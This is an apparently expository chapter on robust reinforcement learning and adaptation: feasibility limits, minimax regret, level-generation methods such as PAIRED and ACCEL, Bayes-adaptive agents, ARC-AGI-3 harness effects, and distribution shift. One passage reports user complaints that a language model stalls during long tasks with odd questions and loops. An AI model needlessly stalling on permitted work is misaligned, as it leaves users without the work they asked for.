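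With three cabinets, the designers could simply forbid the locked one. In a simulator with thousands of possible layouts, writing such rules by hand may be impractical. Lanier and colleagues instead define an environment $\theta$ as feasible if some policy can earn at least $\lambda$ in it:

$$\mathcal{F}^\lambda = \left\{\theta : \max_{\pi} J_\theta(\pi) \ge \lambda\right\}$$

The adversary receives a large penalty for choosing an infeasible environment, so it looks for the hardest feasible one. In the cabinet example, it now puts the bowl in the harder-to-reach cabinet, and the robot learns to try every time.

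A feasibility limit also raises the guarantee in the two-action example when nature chooses the two outcomes separately. Suppose the designers require that an agent which knows the environment can earn the full 4.74. At least one action must then lead to the good state every time. An agent that picks an action at random and switches permanently if that action fails will reach the bad state at most once, so its guarantee is 4.29, compared with 0 without the limit. The set is no longer sa-rectangular, because the limit links the two actions again.

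To find feasible environments in practice, Lanier and colleagues' method repeats these steps:

1. Add a few randomly chosen environments to the adversary's options.
2. For each new environment, train a separate policy to estimate the best achievable return, and mark the environment as infeasible if this is below $\lambda$.
3. Train a new policy for the agent against the adversary's current mix of environments.
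4. Test every policy in every environment, and calculate the best mix of choices for each side.

One test used a small grid world with a platform surrounded by lava. The agent loses 1 point per step, for up to 20 steps, until it finds a hidden goal. Stepping into lava loses 15 points and ends the episode. Some goals are in the lava, so the agent can't reach them safely. With ordinary worst-case training, the adversary always chose such goals, and the agent learned to jump straight into the lava because a failed search would lose more points. Domain randomization led to the same behaviour because most possible goals were in the lava. With $\lambda = -10$, the new method excluded those goals, and the agent learned to search the platform.

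Lanier and colleagues also trained three simulated robots to withstand horizontal forces, some of which were too strong for any policy to handle. Ordinary worst-case training failed consistently. Their method produced robust policies at all three feasibility thresholds they tried for each robot, while domain randomization and regret-based training did well only at some. These 2022 results, like Vinitsky and colleagues' 2020 results, come entirely from simulation.

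The method takes a lot of compute because it trains an extra policy for every environment the adversary considers. If that policy trains badly, a difficult but feasible environment will look infeasible, and the agent won't learn to handle it. The adversary also finds environments by random search, which may miss the worst ones when there are many settings to vary. The designers still have to choose $\lambda$. Too high a value excludes hard environments that the system may meet, and too low a value lets the adversary again choose environments where the agent can do little to improve its result.

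## Training to keep regret low in every environment

An environment where no policy can do well may dominate worst-case training, and Lanier and colleagues' remedy requires designers to choose a feasibility threshold. Regret doesn't need one, because it compares a policy's return with the best return possible in the same environment:

$$\mathrm{Regret}_\theta(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} J_\theta(\pi') - J_\theta(\pi)$$

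If every policy earns nothing in some environment, every policy also has zero regret there, so that environment has no influence on the choice between them. Minimax regret is the objective of making the largest regret as small as possible:

$$\min_{\pi}\;\max_{\theta}\;\mathrm{Regret}_\theta(\pi)$$

Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, trace this rule to Savage's work in decision theory. They match worst-case training to Wald's maximin principle, and domain randomization to Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, which treats possibilities as equally likely when there is no reason to favour one.

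### The two-action example under regret

Suppose again that $p$ is fixed between 0 and 1 and the designers don't know its value. An agent that knew $p$ would always take the better action and earn $4.74\max(p, 1-p)$.

The agent that flips a fair coin in every round has a worst-case return of 2.37. Grand-Clément's alternative, which sticks with whichever action its first outcome favoured, has the same worst-case return, so this measure doesn't distinguish the two.

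The coin-flipper's regret is $4.74\max(p,1-p) - 2.37$, which is zero at $p = 1/2$ and rises to 2.37 at $p = 0$ and $p = 1$.

The agent that follows its first outcome reaches the good state half the time in the first round and with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$ in every later one. For $p$ of at least $1/2$, its regret is

$$4.737p - 0.45 - 3.837\bigl[p^2 + (1-p)^2\bigr] = -4.287 + 12.411p - 7.674p^2$$

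This curve peaks at $p = 12.411/(2\times 7.674) = 0.81$, where the regret is 0.73. The curve for $p$ below $1/2$ is the mirror image. The largest regret is thus 0.73 for this agent and 2.37 for the coin-flipper, so the agent that learns is better by the minimax regret criterion.

The regret at $p = 1$ is only 0.45, because the first outcome always indicates the right action. At $p = 0.81$ it indicates the wrong one 19% of the time, and the agent never reconsiders. An agent that in each round takes the action most outcomes so far have favoured has a largest regret of about 0.51. If the agent had no memory, using regret wouldn't change the designers' choice, because a policy that takes action 1 with a fixed probability $x$ has a largest regret of $4.74\max(x,1-x)$, which is lowest for the coin-flipper ($x = 0.5$).

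### When low regret still allows failure

A policy that minimizes maximum regret can still fail badly in some environments. Suppose the best possible return is 100 in a mild environment and 20 in a harsh one. A cautious policy earns 60 and 20, and a bold policy earns 95 and 0. The cautious policy's largest regret is 40, in the mild environment, and the bold policy's is 20, in the harsh one, so the bold policy minimizes the maximum regret. If a return of 0 means a broken robot, the designers may well prefer the cautious policy.

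Dennis and colleagues prove that this can't happen if the rewards separate success from failure widely enough. Suppose all successes earn returns in one band, all failures earn returns in a lower band, and the gap between the bands is wider than either band. Suppose also that some policy succeeds wherever success is possible. That policy's regret never exceeds the width of the wider band, while a policy that fails where it could have succeeded has regret at least as large as the gap. Minimax regret therefore selects a policy that succeeds wherever success is possible.

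In the example, successes range from 20 to 100 but the lowest success is only 20 above failure, so the theorem doesn't apply. If breaking the robot counted as −100, that gap and the bold policy's largest regret would both be 120, and minimax regret would select the cautious policy. So designers who use regret still have to decide how bad a failure is.

### Generating levels with PAIRED

Training for low regret requires finding the environments where regret is high. Dennis and colleagues call the general task unsupervised environment design. Developers supply an environment with free parameters, such as the positions of the walls in a maze, but don't specify how likely each setting is. An algorithm then chooses settings to train on and changes its choices as the agent improves. Researchers use the word "level", as in a video game, for an environment with all its parameters set.

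Choosing levels at random rarely produces a proper maze, because scattered blocks seldom form long walls. A worst-case adversary simply walls off the goal. Dennis and colleagues' method, PAIRED, avoids both problems with three players:

1. A generator, which is itself a neural network, lays out a level.
2. The agent and a second agent each attempt the level several times.
3. The algorithm estimates the agent's regret as the second agent's best return minus the agent's average return.
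4. The generator and the second agent train to increase this number, and the agent trains to reduce it.

If the goal is unreachable, both agents fail and the generator gets no reward. It gets the most reward from levels that the second agent can solve and the first can't. Once the first agent learns to solve them, the generator has to make harder ones, so the levels tend to stay just beyond what the first agent can do.

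The accuracy of the estimate depends on how well the second agent performs, though. If a maze is solvable but neither agent solves it, its estimated regret is zero. The generator is also hard to train because it places many blocks before it receives a single reward, so it's difficult to determine which blocks affected that reward.

### Replaying and editing levels

A later method, prioritized level replay, does without a trained generator. It draws levels at random, estimates the agent's regret on each, and stores the ones with the highest estimates for training. Random drawing becomes less useful as levels get larger, because few random levels are hard in an interesting way. Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, therefore added small edits. Their method, ACCEL, repeats one of two procedures, chosen at random:

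- It draws a new level, runs the agent there without training it, and stores the level if the estimated regret is high.
- It trains the agent on a stored level, then edits that level, for example by adding or removing a few walls. It runs the agent on the edited version and stores that too if the estimated regret is high.

ACCEL began with empty rooms, and its mazes soon had more walls and longer solutions than those of the other methods. Parker-Holder and colleagues trained the agents for about 350 million steps, then tested them on unfamiliar mazes designed by people. With the best and worst quarters of the results left out, agents trained with ACCEL solved close to 100% of these mazes, while agents trained with replay without edits solved less than 80%. ACCEL also produced levels about as complex as those of POET, an earlier evolutionary method, using less than 0.05% of POET's training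 steps.

Editing works only if similar levels have similar regret. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) give a case where they don't in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*. Their mazes contain a key and a locked door. In most random mazes the agent can ignore both, but if the door blocks the only route, the agent must fetch the key first. Moving one wall can therefore make an easy maze much harder.

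### Estimating regret

Exact regret depends on the best policy for each level, which usually can't be calculated, so replay methods use rougher estimates. One, positive value loss, measures how much better the agent's runs turned out than it had predicted. Another is the highest return the agent has achieved on a level so far, minus the return it expects there.

Both estimates can miss the levels that matter most. Mead and colleagues point out that runs on very hard levels tend to go worse than predicted, which gives a low positive value loss. The other estimate needs at least one good run, which the agent may never have on such a level. Both estimates therefore favour levels that the agent already solves often. Mead and colleagues credit *No Regrets* (Rutherford and colleagues, 2024) with identifying this bias.

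Rutherford and colleagues proposed selecting levels by learnability instead. If the agent solves a level with probability $q$, the level's learnability is $q(1-q)$. This is 0.25 when the agent succeeds half the time, 0.09 when it succeeds nine times in ten, and 0 when it always succeeds or always fails. *DiscoGen* (2026) describes the method as scoring a large batch of random levels, then training on a mixture of the highest-scoring ones and random ones. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) also uses learnability to choose levels. However, measuring $q$ takes many runs per level, and the minimax regret guarantee no longer applies.

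Mead and colleagues kept regret but changed the estimate. Suppose an agent expects to earn 0.3 at the start of a maze and at some point reaches a position from which it expects 0.8 in total. If the maze has no random events and these expectations are right, a policy that repeats those moves would earn 0.8. The agent's regret is therefore at least 0.5, even if it later takes a wrong turn and fails. For a run with states $s_t$ and rewards $r_t$, the bound is

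$$\mathrm{Regret} \;\ge\; \max_{t}\left[\sum_{k<t}\gamma^k r_k + \gamma^t V(s_t)\right] - V(s_0)$$

where $V$ is the expected return from each state. Learned values of $V$ can be too high, so an unsolvable maze might seem promising. To prevent this, Mead and colleagues give a score of zero to any level the agent has never solved, which also excludes solvable levels that it has yet to solve once.

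In the mazes with keys, replay with either older estimate did very badly, and selection by learnability did poorly. Replay with the new estimate did much better. A generator that used the new estimate did best. It built each maze while the agent explored it, so the generator received rewards along the way. Its lead grew when the training mazes were larger, but training took about four times as long as with replay.

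*TRACED* (Cho, Im and colleagues, 2025) supplements positive value loss with a measure of how badly a learned model predicts the agent's next observation. It also favours levels where training most reduces the estimated regret on other levels. With the same number of updates and 6% more computing time, its agents solved 22% more of the test mazes than ACCEL's did. On six terrains for a simulated two-legged walker, they averaged a return of 90, compared with 50 for ACCEL's agents and a maximum of 300. Their return was still below zero on the terrains with stairs or pits.

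Much larger mazes remained difficult. On grids of 51 by 51 squares, Cho and colleagues' agents solved 27% and the best ACCEL agents 20%. On grids of 100 by 100, the figures were 10% and 12%. Results varied so much between training runs that neither difference is good evidence that one method is better. Mead and colleagues call the field's current environments toys and suggest learned world models as a way to get more complex ones. *COvolve* (2026) instead has language models generate both environments and policies.

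### When the largest regret cannot fall

Training can't remove all regret, because the best policy for a level relies on something the agent can't know. In the two-action example, an agent that doesn't know whether $p$ is 0 or 1 has to guess in the first round. A wrong guess adds 0.9 to its regret, so training can't bring its largest regret below 0.45.

Regret that an agent can't reduce on one level can stop it from learning on others, as Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025) explain in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, citing Beukman and colleagues (2024). Suppose an agent can't get a return above 0.7 on a level where 1 is possible, so its regret there stays at 0.3. On a second level its regret is 0.2, and it could learn to remove all of it. The largest regret would still be 0.3, so this improvement doesn't count under minimax regret. An adversary that always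 picks the level with the highest regret would never train the agent on the second level.

Learnability doesn't solve this problem, because it can stay high when the agent has nothing left to learn. If luck limits the agent to a 70% success rate on a level, the level's learnability is still 0.21 once the agent reaches that rate, close to the maximum of 0.25.

A better protection is to keep training on a variety of levels. Monette and colleagues note that replay methods tend to work best when the agent also trains on some random levels. In their method, the adversary gets a bonus for spreading its choices, and its best response is to choose each level with probability proportional to $e^{s/\alpha}$, where $s$ is the regret and $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the level with a regret of 0.3 would get 73% of the training and the one with 0.2 would get 27%, so the agent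 would continue to learn on the second level.

### Chance events whose frequency matters

Selecting hard levels changes how often the agent meets chance events. *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a self-driving car on roads with ice that it can't see in advance. Icy roads are hard, so the algorithm selects many of them, and the car learns that ice is common and drives slowly in all weather. Jiang and colleagues call this shift in frequency curriculum-induced covariate shift, where a curriculum is the sequence of levels an agent trains on.

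The distortion matters only while the agent is uncertain. If the car could detect the ice, it would learn to drive slowly on icy roads and fast on dry ones, regardless of how often each occurred in training.

A simple remedy is to draw ice at its real frequency and let the algorithm choose everything else about the road. The car then gets little practice on ice. Jiang and colleagues' method, SAMPLR, keeps the extra icy roads but corrects what the agent learns from them:

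1. The algorithm selects roads as before, with as much ice as it likes.
2. At each step, it calculates how likely ice would be in reality, given everything the car has observed so far.
3. It sets the simulator to a state drawn with that probability, carries out the car's action there, and trains the car on the result.

If 2% of real roads are icy, nearly all of these substitute states are dry before anything unusual happens, so the car learns that driving fast is reasonable. If the wheels then slip, which is 50 times as likely on ice, the probability of ice rises from 2% to about 50%, and the car learns how to act at those odds. It gets plenty of practice at this because the selected roads are often icy.

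In two test domains, Jiang and colleagues found that SAMPLR learned robust policies where ordinary replay failed. SAMPLR requires a simulator that can start from any chosen state, and designers must know or estimate how often the chance events really occur. The second requirement is awkward because minimax regret appeals mainly to people who don't know these frequencies, though designers need them only for events the agent can't detect in time.

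### Whether training reaches the objective

The early guarantees for regret-based methods apply at an equilibrium, where neither the agent nor the adversary can gain by changing its strategy alone. Dennis and colleagues did not prove that training reaches such an equilibrium. Monette and colleagues consider it unlikely to do so when the agent and the adversary are both neural networks, because known convergence results don't cover that kind of problem.

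They replace the generator network with a list of probabilities $y_i$, one for each level in a fixed set, and train on

$$\min_x \max_y \left[\sum_i y_i\, s_i(x) - \alpha \sum_i y_i \log y_i\right]$$

Here $x$ stands for the weights of the agent's network and $s_i(x)$ for the agent's regret on level $i$. The last term is the bonus for spreading choices, which gives the adversary a single best response to each version of the agent. If the adversary also learns much faster than the agent, training provably reaches a policy that small changes to the weights can barely improve.

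This is weaker than the original guarantee of success on every solvable level, because a policy that small changes can't improve may still be far from the best one. The proof also covers only the best version of the agent found during training, which may not be the last. In practice, Monette and colleagues often replaced levels during training and used learnability instead of regret, so the theorem doesn't cover those versions of the method.

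Their method nevertheless beat earlier ones on two of three benchmarks. In small mazes, where they could calculate regret exactly, training on it gave by far the best results on the hardest solvable levels. In XLand-Minigrid, a more varied set of grid tasks where they had to estimate regret, the method beat earlier ones only when it used learnability. The contrast suggests that poor estimates cause much of the trouble with regret-based training, although the two benchmarks differ in other ways.

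## Learning the environment after deployment

A robot that behaves the same way everywhere has to compromise between the floors it might meet. The robot in the earlier example can walk fast, for a reward of 10 per round on a dry floor and nothing on a slippery one, or slowly, for a reward of 6 on either. If both floors are equally likely and it never finds out which one it is on, it should always walk slowly.

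A robot that can learn does better. Over ten rounds, walking slowly earns 60. A robot that starts fast and slows down for good if it slips earns 100 on a dry floor and 54 on a slippery one, or 77 on average. Starting fast earns less in the first round (5 on average instead of 6), but the robot learns from the result which floor it is on.

Learning in use also helps when the environment changes after training, for example as a robot's parts wear.

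### The Bayes-adaptive agent

In theory, the best way to learn in use is to keep a probability for every environment that might be the real one. These probabilities form the agent's belief $b(\theta)$. When the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and reaches $s'$, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

$$b'(\theta) = \frac{b(\theta)\,P_\theta(s'\mid s,a)}{\sum_{\theta'} b(\theta')\,P_{\theta'}(s'\mid s,a)}$$

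Suppose that in the two-action example $p$ is either 0.8 or 0.2, and the agent starts with a belief of 50% in each. It takes action 1 and reaches the good state. This outcome has probability 0.8 in one environment and 0.2 in the other, so the belief that $p = 0.8$ rises to

$$\frac{0.5\times 0.8}{0.5\times 0.8 + 0.5\times 0.2} = 0.8$$

A second success raises it to 0.94, and a failure after that lowers it back to 0.8. Each success multiplies the odds by four, and each failure divides them by four.

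A Bayes-adaptive agent chooses its actions by looking ahead to the beliefs they will lead to. The value of being in state $s$ with belief $b$ is

$$V(s,b) = \max_a\; \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim b,\; s'\sim P_\theta}\bigl[r(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s',b')\bigr]$$

An action can therefore be worth taking for its reward or for what it reveals, since a more accurate belief $b'$ leads to better choices later. In the two-action example, both actions reveal the same amount about $p$, so the agent can take the one it thinks more likely to succeed. On the unknown floor, only walking fast reveals anything, so it is the better first move even though its average reward is lower.

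Aljalbout and colleagues define a robot's policy as a rule that turns a belief into an action. Nobody can calculate the best such rule for a real robot. Even twenty uncertain settings with ten possible values each make $10^{20}$ possible environments, and the robot would have to plan for every belief it might form about them. Control engineers call this problem dual control, and Fujinami and colleagues describe it as generally intractable. They therefore consider only controllers that add up the last few observations with fixed weights, and they gradually increase the number of observations during training until the controller performs well enough.

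### Why limited training data hides part of the environment

An agent needs a belief when its sensors miss something, as when a robot can't measure friction. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) argue in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* that an agent that sees everything also needs one if it has trained on only a few situations.

They imagine a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters in a zoo it has never visited. It can peek through the windows of every habitat, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or it can read a hand-drawn map at the entrance. The map always shows where the otters are, so the robot has all the information it needs. In the training zoos, the robot learns to read every map perfectly, and ordinary reinforcement learning teaches it to rely on the map. In new zoos, it will misread some maps. If it misreads more than 5% of them, it should have peeked, even though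 peeking was the worse choice in every training zoo.

The map shows the location, but the robot doesn't know the correct rule for reading maps, because several rules fit the few maps it has seen. Each rule corresponds to a different possible environment, and the robot can't see which one it is in. Ghosh and colleagues call the resulting problem an epistemic POMDP. At the start of each episode, an environment $\mathcal{M}$ is drawn from those that are consistent with the training data $\mathcal{D}$, in proportion to their probability, and the agent acts in it without being told which it is. If the initial probabilities were right, a policy's average return in this problem equals its expected return after deployment:

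$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{M}\sim P(\mathcal{M}\mid\mathcal{D})}\bigl[J_{\mathcal{M}}(\pi)\bigr]$$

This is the objective of domain randomization, except that the distribution over environments reflects the uncertainty that remains after training on the data, instead of a range that someone chose.

Ghosh and colleagues demonstrate the problem with an agent that has to name the item of clothing in a picture and loses 1 point for every wrong guess until it gets the answer right. Suppose a picture's correct label is "shirt" with probability 90% and "coat" with probability 10%. Ordinary training produces an agent that always guesses "shirt", so one time in ten it repeats the wrong answer forever. An agent with memory guesses "shirt" and then, if that was wrong, "coat", which averages 0.1 wrong guesses. The best an agent without memory can do is guess at random in proportion to the square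 roots of the probabilities. It then guesses "shirt" three times as often as "coat" and averages 0.6 wrong guesses.

Randomness therefore helps a forgetful agent, but the agent should vary its guesses only where it is unsure. Ghosh and colleagues prove that encouraging randomness equally everywhere, as many training methods do, can still produce a policy far worse than the best one.

Ghosh and colleagues' method, LEEP, approximates this. It draws four overlapping samples of the training levels, trains one policy on each, and penalises each policy for differing from a combined one. The combined policy gives weight to any action to which at least one of the four gives a high probability. They tested LEEP on four video games with automatically generated levels, using 200 levels for training. On unfamiliar levels it beat ordinary PPO in three games and matched it in the fourth. With only 50 training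 mazes, the ordinary agent got worse at new mazes as training went on and ended up worse than the untrained policy it started from, while LEEP avoided this decline.

These results are stronger evidence for the diagnosis than for learning after deployment. LEEP's policy has no memory, so it hedges between possible environments without learning which one it is in. Ghosh and colleagues also acknowledge that four samples only crudely approximate the uncertainty that the data leave.

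### Four ways to adapt

Developers cannot compute exact beliefs, so they train networks to do something similar. The methods differ in what changes after deployment: the network's internal state, an estimate of the hidden settings, the weights, or the text in a language model's context.

**Recurrent policies.** Meta-reinforcement learning trains an agent to learn quickly:

1. The simulator draws an environment and doesn't reveal its settings.
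2. The agent acts there for a while, carrying an internal state from step to step. If the task has several attempts, the state carries over from one to the next.
3. Training adjusts the weights to increase the total return, including what the agent loses while it finds its way.
4. After deployment the weights stay fixed, and only the internal state changes.

During training, the network learns to store information about the past that helps the agent get more reward, without anyone programming Bayes' rule into it. The network controlling OpenAI's robot hand, for instance, kept track of the block's size. In the two-action example, this kind of memory raised the average return from 2.37 to 4.29.

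How long the agent stays in each environment during training determines whether it learns to explore. If it spent only one round on the unknown floor, it would learn to walk slowly, because it would have no later rounds in which to use what it learned about the floor. With ten rounds, it would learn to start fast.

**Rapid motor adaptation.** Kumar and colleagues introduced this method for a four-legged robot in 2021. It splits the work between two networks:

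1. In simulation, an encoder compresses the true friction, payload and motor strength into a short list of numbers $z$. A walking policy receives $z$ along with the robot's state and learns by reinforcement learning.
2. A second network, the adaptation module, sees only the robot's recent states and actions, and learns to predict $z$ from them. This is ordinary supervised learning, because the simulator knows the right answer.
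3. On the real robot, where nobody knows the true settings, the module keeps estimating $z$ from the last fraction of a second and passes the estimate to the policy.

A leg that moves less than commanded suggests a heavy load or a weak motor, and the policy responds within a few steps. The drawback is that the policy was always given $z$ while it learned to walk, so nothing in training encouraged it to seek information. If ordinary walking doesn't reveal the floor's friction, the robot won't take extra actions to measure it.

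**Updating the weights in use.** The first two methods can infer only the kinds of variation that someone put into the simulator. Hansen and Wang (2021), in *Self-supervised policy adaptation during deployment*, describe a method called PAD that needs no list of possible variations. Its difficulty is that a deployed robot usually receives no reward to learn from, so PAD gives it a second task that it can mark by itself:

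1. The network has a shared encoder, which turns camera images into features, and two heads. One chooses actions. The other looks at two consecutive images and works out which action the robot took between them.
2. In simulation, the network trains on both tasks together.
3. After deployment, the robot compares the second head's answer with the action it really took, which it knows because it chose it.
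4. It uses the error to adjust the encoder after every step, then acts with the adjusted encoder.

If the lighting changes, the second head makes mistakes, and correcting them trains the encoder to handle the new light. The action head uses the same encoder, so it should benefit too. Hansen and Wang tested PAD on a real robot arm with a high-friction tablecloth and with moving disco lights, and report that its success rate was nearly as high as in simulation. They compared it with a policy trained on the same two tasks but not updated afterwards, so the benefit came from the updates during use and not just from the extra training task.

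PAD assumes that getting better at the second task also makes the robot better at the first, but a robot may get better at recognising its own movements without getting better at grasping. PAD also assumes that the goal stays the same, because the robot could not learn from the second task that people now want something else.

Larger changes to a robot may still require a pause for retraining. For example, Dao and Fern's robot with a spring tied to one leg came close to its target only after they retrained its policy in a corrected simulator, and the robot couldn't be retrained that way while walking.

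Large language models can adapt to an environment through **in-context learning**, which doesn't change their weights. A model's next output depends on its context, which is the text and images it is currently processing. If the context includes the model's earlier attempts and their results, the model can use them in its next attempt. The context stores this information as a recurrent network's internal state does, but it can also hold explicit hypotheses, such as "the red tile opens the door". The model doesn't need training on the particular environment if it can work out the rules from what it sees.

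### ARC-AGI-3 as a test of unfamiliar environments

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, tests this ability directly with small turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to work out what the actions do and what the goal is, and then reach it. People can solve all of the games.

When the foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for OpenAI's model in September, 62.7% and 99.9%. The model got both scores on the same day, in setups that differed mainly in the harness, the software that shows the model each state of the game, carries out its moves and controls how much of its earlier work the model can still see.

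With the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write for itself. The Provider Adapter harness preserves its internal reasoning from one request to the next, and compresses a long history instead of dropping it. The two headline scores also come from different settings for how long the model reasons, but the gap remains when these are equal:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
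|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |

More reasoning helped a great deal with the Standard harness but made almost no difference with the other harness, perhaps because a model that keeps its earlier reasoning doesn't have to work the game out again from its notes.

In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported the same effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. One setting retained the model's reasoning, and the other compressed its history. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with these settings.

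Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, attributes the higher score to the harness, and Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* points out that rival developers can't use that harness. Those are good reasons to compare models by the Standard score. But the higher score is more informative about whether a deployed system can learn an unfamiliar environment, because developers can deploy the model with its memory intact. Forgetting most of its reasoning between moves puts an agent at a disadvantage that has little to do with its ability to learn.

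Astra also learned efficiently. It needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, and according to Live Science it took 51.7% fewer per level on average. While playing, it in effect built a small simulator of each game. ARC Prize observed that it wrote the game's rules as logical statements and invented a shorthand for tracking the state and planning moves.

In November, TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported the newest result, a 100% score for GPT-6.2 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, and said ARC Prize had confirmed it. The article doesn't name the harness, so the score doesn't establish a rise from 62.7%. It also reports user complaints that the model stops during long tasks to ask odd questions and repeats steps in loops.

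Success in these games doesn't guarantee success in ordinary work. Live Science reports that ARC Prize itself cautions that closed, deterministic puzzles don't capture the complexity of the real world. In a deterministic game, the same move in the same state always has the same result, so one observation can be enough to learn what a move does in that state. But in the two-action example with $p$ at 0.8 or 0.2, the agent is still wrong one time in five after its first observation.

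### When one mistake is final

Starting fast on the unknown floor was a good idea only because a slip lost the robot only one round. Suppose instead that a slip breaks the robot, so it earns nothing afterwards. Starting fast then earns either 100 or 0, an average of 50, which is less than the 60 it earns by walking slowly for all ten rounds.

A safer test may help. Say the robot can spend one round pressing a foot sideways, and that the foot slides 90% of the time on a slippery floor and 20% of the time on a dry one. If it doesn't slide, the probability that the floor is dry rises from 50% to

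$$\frac{0.5\times 0.8}{0.5\times 0.8 + 0.5\times 0.1} = 0.89$$

and the robot walks fast. If it slides, the robot walks slowly. This plan earns 65.7 on average, more than walking slowly throughout, so a Bayes-adaptive agent would prefer it. Yet it breaks the robot one time in twenty, when the floor is slippery but the foot happens to hold. Designers who can't accept that must give a fall a larger penalty or forbid fast walking until the evidence is stronger.

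The robot can learn the foot test in simulation, where falls do no damage. That works if the simulator's floors are slippery in the same way as real ones. Otherwise the robot may rely on a test that doesn't work on real floors.

### When the real environment is not among those considered

Bayes' rule can't raise a probability that starts at zero. If the agent believes that $p$ is either 0.8 or 0.2 but it is really 0.5, no amount of evidence will correct the belief. The agent also won't stay undecided between the two values. After a hundred rounds, chance can easily produce ten more successes than failures, or the reverse. Each extra success or failure multiplies the odds by four, so the agent would then favor a wrong value by about a million to one. The error does no harm here because both actions are equally good at $p = 0.5$, but an agent that misjudges a floor with the same confidence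 may fall.

The agent can also go wrong by assuming that the environment stays fixed. Suppose $p$ is 0.8 for a hundred rounds and the agent takes action 1 throughout, with about 80 successes and 20 failures. If $p$ then drops to 0.2, it takes about another hundred rounds for new failures to cancel the surplus of 60 successes, and until then the agent keeps choosing the wrong action. An agent that gives less weight to old evidence would detect the change sooner, but it would be less certain when nothing has changed. An opponent could exploit either agent by choosing what the agent observes.

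Trained networks don't apply Bayes' rule exactly, and outside their training range they may do better or worse than the rule would. Rapid motor adaptation has no dependable way to represent a fault that never occurred in the simulator, because $z$ describes only the settings that varied there. The module will still produce an estimate, and the policy will act on it. Hansen and Wang present PAD as a promising alternative for truly unknown environments. PAD doesn't require anyone to list the variations, but it still depends on its second task remaining a good guide to the first.

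### Testing a policy that keeps changing

Engineers can test a fixed policy many times and then deploy exactly what they tested. But a recurrent policy or a language model can behave differently with the same weights, depending on what it has experienced, so testers have to cover histories as well as situations. For example, Astra's score at one effort setting rose from 54.8% to 99.9%, with the same weights, when the harness kept more of the past.

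Updating the weights makes testing harder still. A robot that acts fifty times a second and updates at every step uses 180,000 slightly different policies in an hour, and engineers have tested only the first. They can test the update rule in many simulated environments, limit how far the weights may move, and restore the original policy if performance drops. But detecting a drop requires some measure of success after deployment, and PAD was designed for robots that receive no reward then.

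Even a few unmeasured changes can make test results misleading. According to an OpenAI employee cited by TecStudio, early evaluations of GPT-6.2 Astra differed from the public's reaction partly because some people had tried the model before OpenAI changed it in the last days before release, with no new tests in between.

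## Does robustness come from the data or from the training method?

To help a system cope with unfamiliar environments, designers can train it on more varied data or change the training objective. Domain randomization mainly does the first, while worst-case training does the second. Researchers have compared the two approaches most thoroughly on prediction tasks, where a model receives an input $x$, such as a photograph, and predicts an answer $y$, such as the name of the animal in it. In these tasks, the model's mistakes don't affect its later inputs, so it is easier to change the data or the method while keeping everything else the same.

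Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimization (ERM), looks for the model with the lowest average error on the training examples. This works well if the deployment data come from the same distribution as those examples, but the distribution can shift in several ways.

### Three kinds of shift

Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, give the usual definitions of the first two:

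- **Covariate shift.** The inputs change, but the probability of each answer given the input, $p(y\mid x)$, stays the same. A model trained on daytime photographs may have to recognise animals at night, but a cat is still a cat.
- **Label shift.** The answers become more or less common, but $p(x\mid y)$ stays the same. Suppose 80% of patients with flu have a fever, compared with 10% of other patients. If a tenth of patients have flu, a feverish patient has it with probability 47%. In an epidemic where half of them have it, the probability is 89%.
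- **A changed relation between input and answer.** A model that predicts house prices from size and location will be wrong after the market falls by a third. The houses are the same, but the right answers are different, and the old data don't show by how much.

### A group that becomes more common

Suppose a diagnostic model makes errors on 20% of patients in one group and 2% of everyone else. The group makes up 10% of the training data, so the model's average error on that data is $0.1\times 20\% + 0.9\times 2\% = 3.8\%$. If the group makes up half of the patients in deployment, the average error rises to 11%, even though the error rates for the group and for everyone else stay the same.

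*Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) uses the term subpopulation shift for cases like this, where training and deployment contain the same groups in different proportions. Now suppose the designers could have trained a second model that is better for the group but worse for everyone else:

| | Error in the group | Error elsewhere | Average in training | Average in deployment |
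|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 20% | 2% | 3.8% | 11% |
| Second model | 8% | 4% | 4.4% | 6% |

Ordinary training picks the first model because its average training error is lower. The second is better once the group makes up more than a seventh of the patients.

### Three remedies and what they require

**Reweighting** counts each training example in proportion to how much more common it is in deployment. If $\ell$ is the error on an example, then

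$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{deploy}}[\ell] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\bigl[w(x,y)\,\ell\bigr], \qquad w(x,y) = \frac{p_{\text{deploy}}(x,y)}{p_{\text{train}}(x,y)}$$

In the example, patients in the group get a weight of $0.5/0.1 = 5$ and the others $0.5/0.9 = 0.56$. The first model's weighted training error is then 11% and the second's is 6%, so training picks the second.

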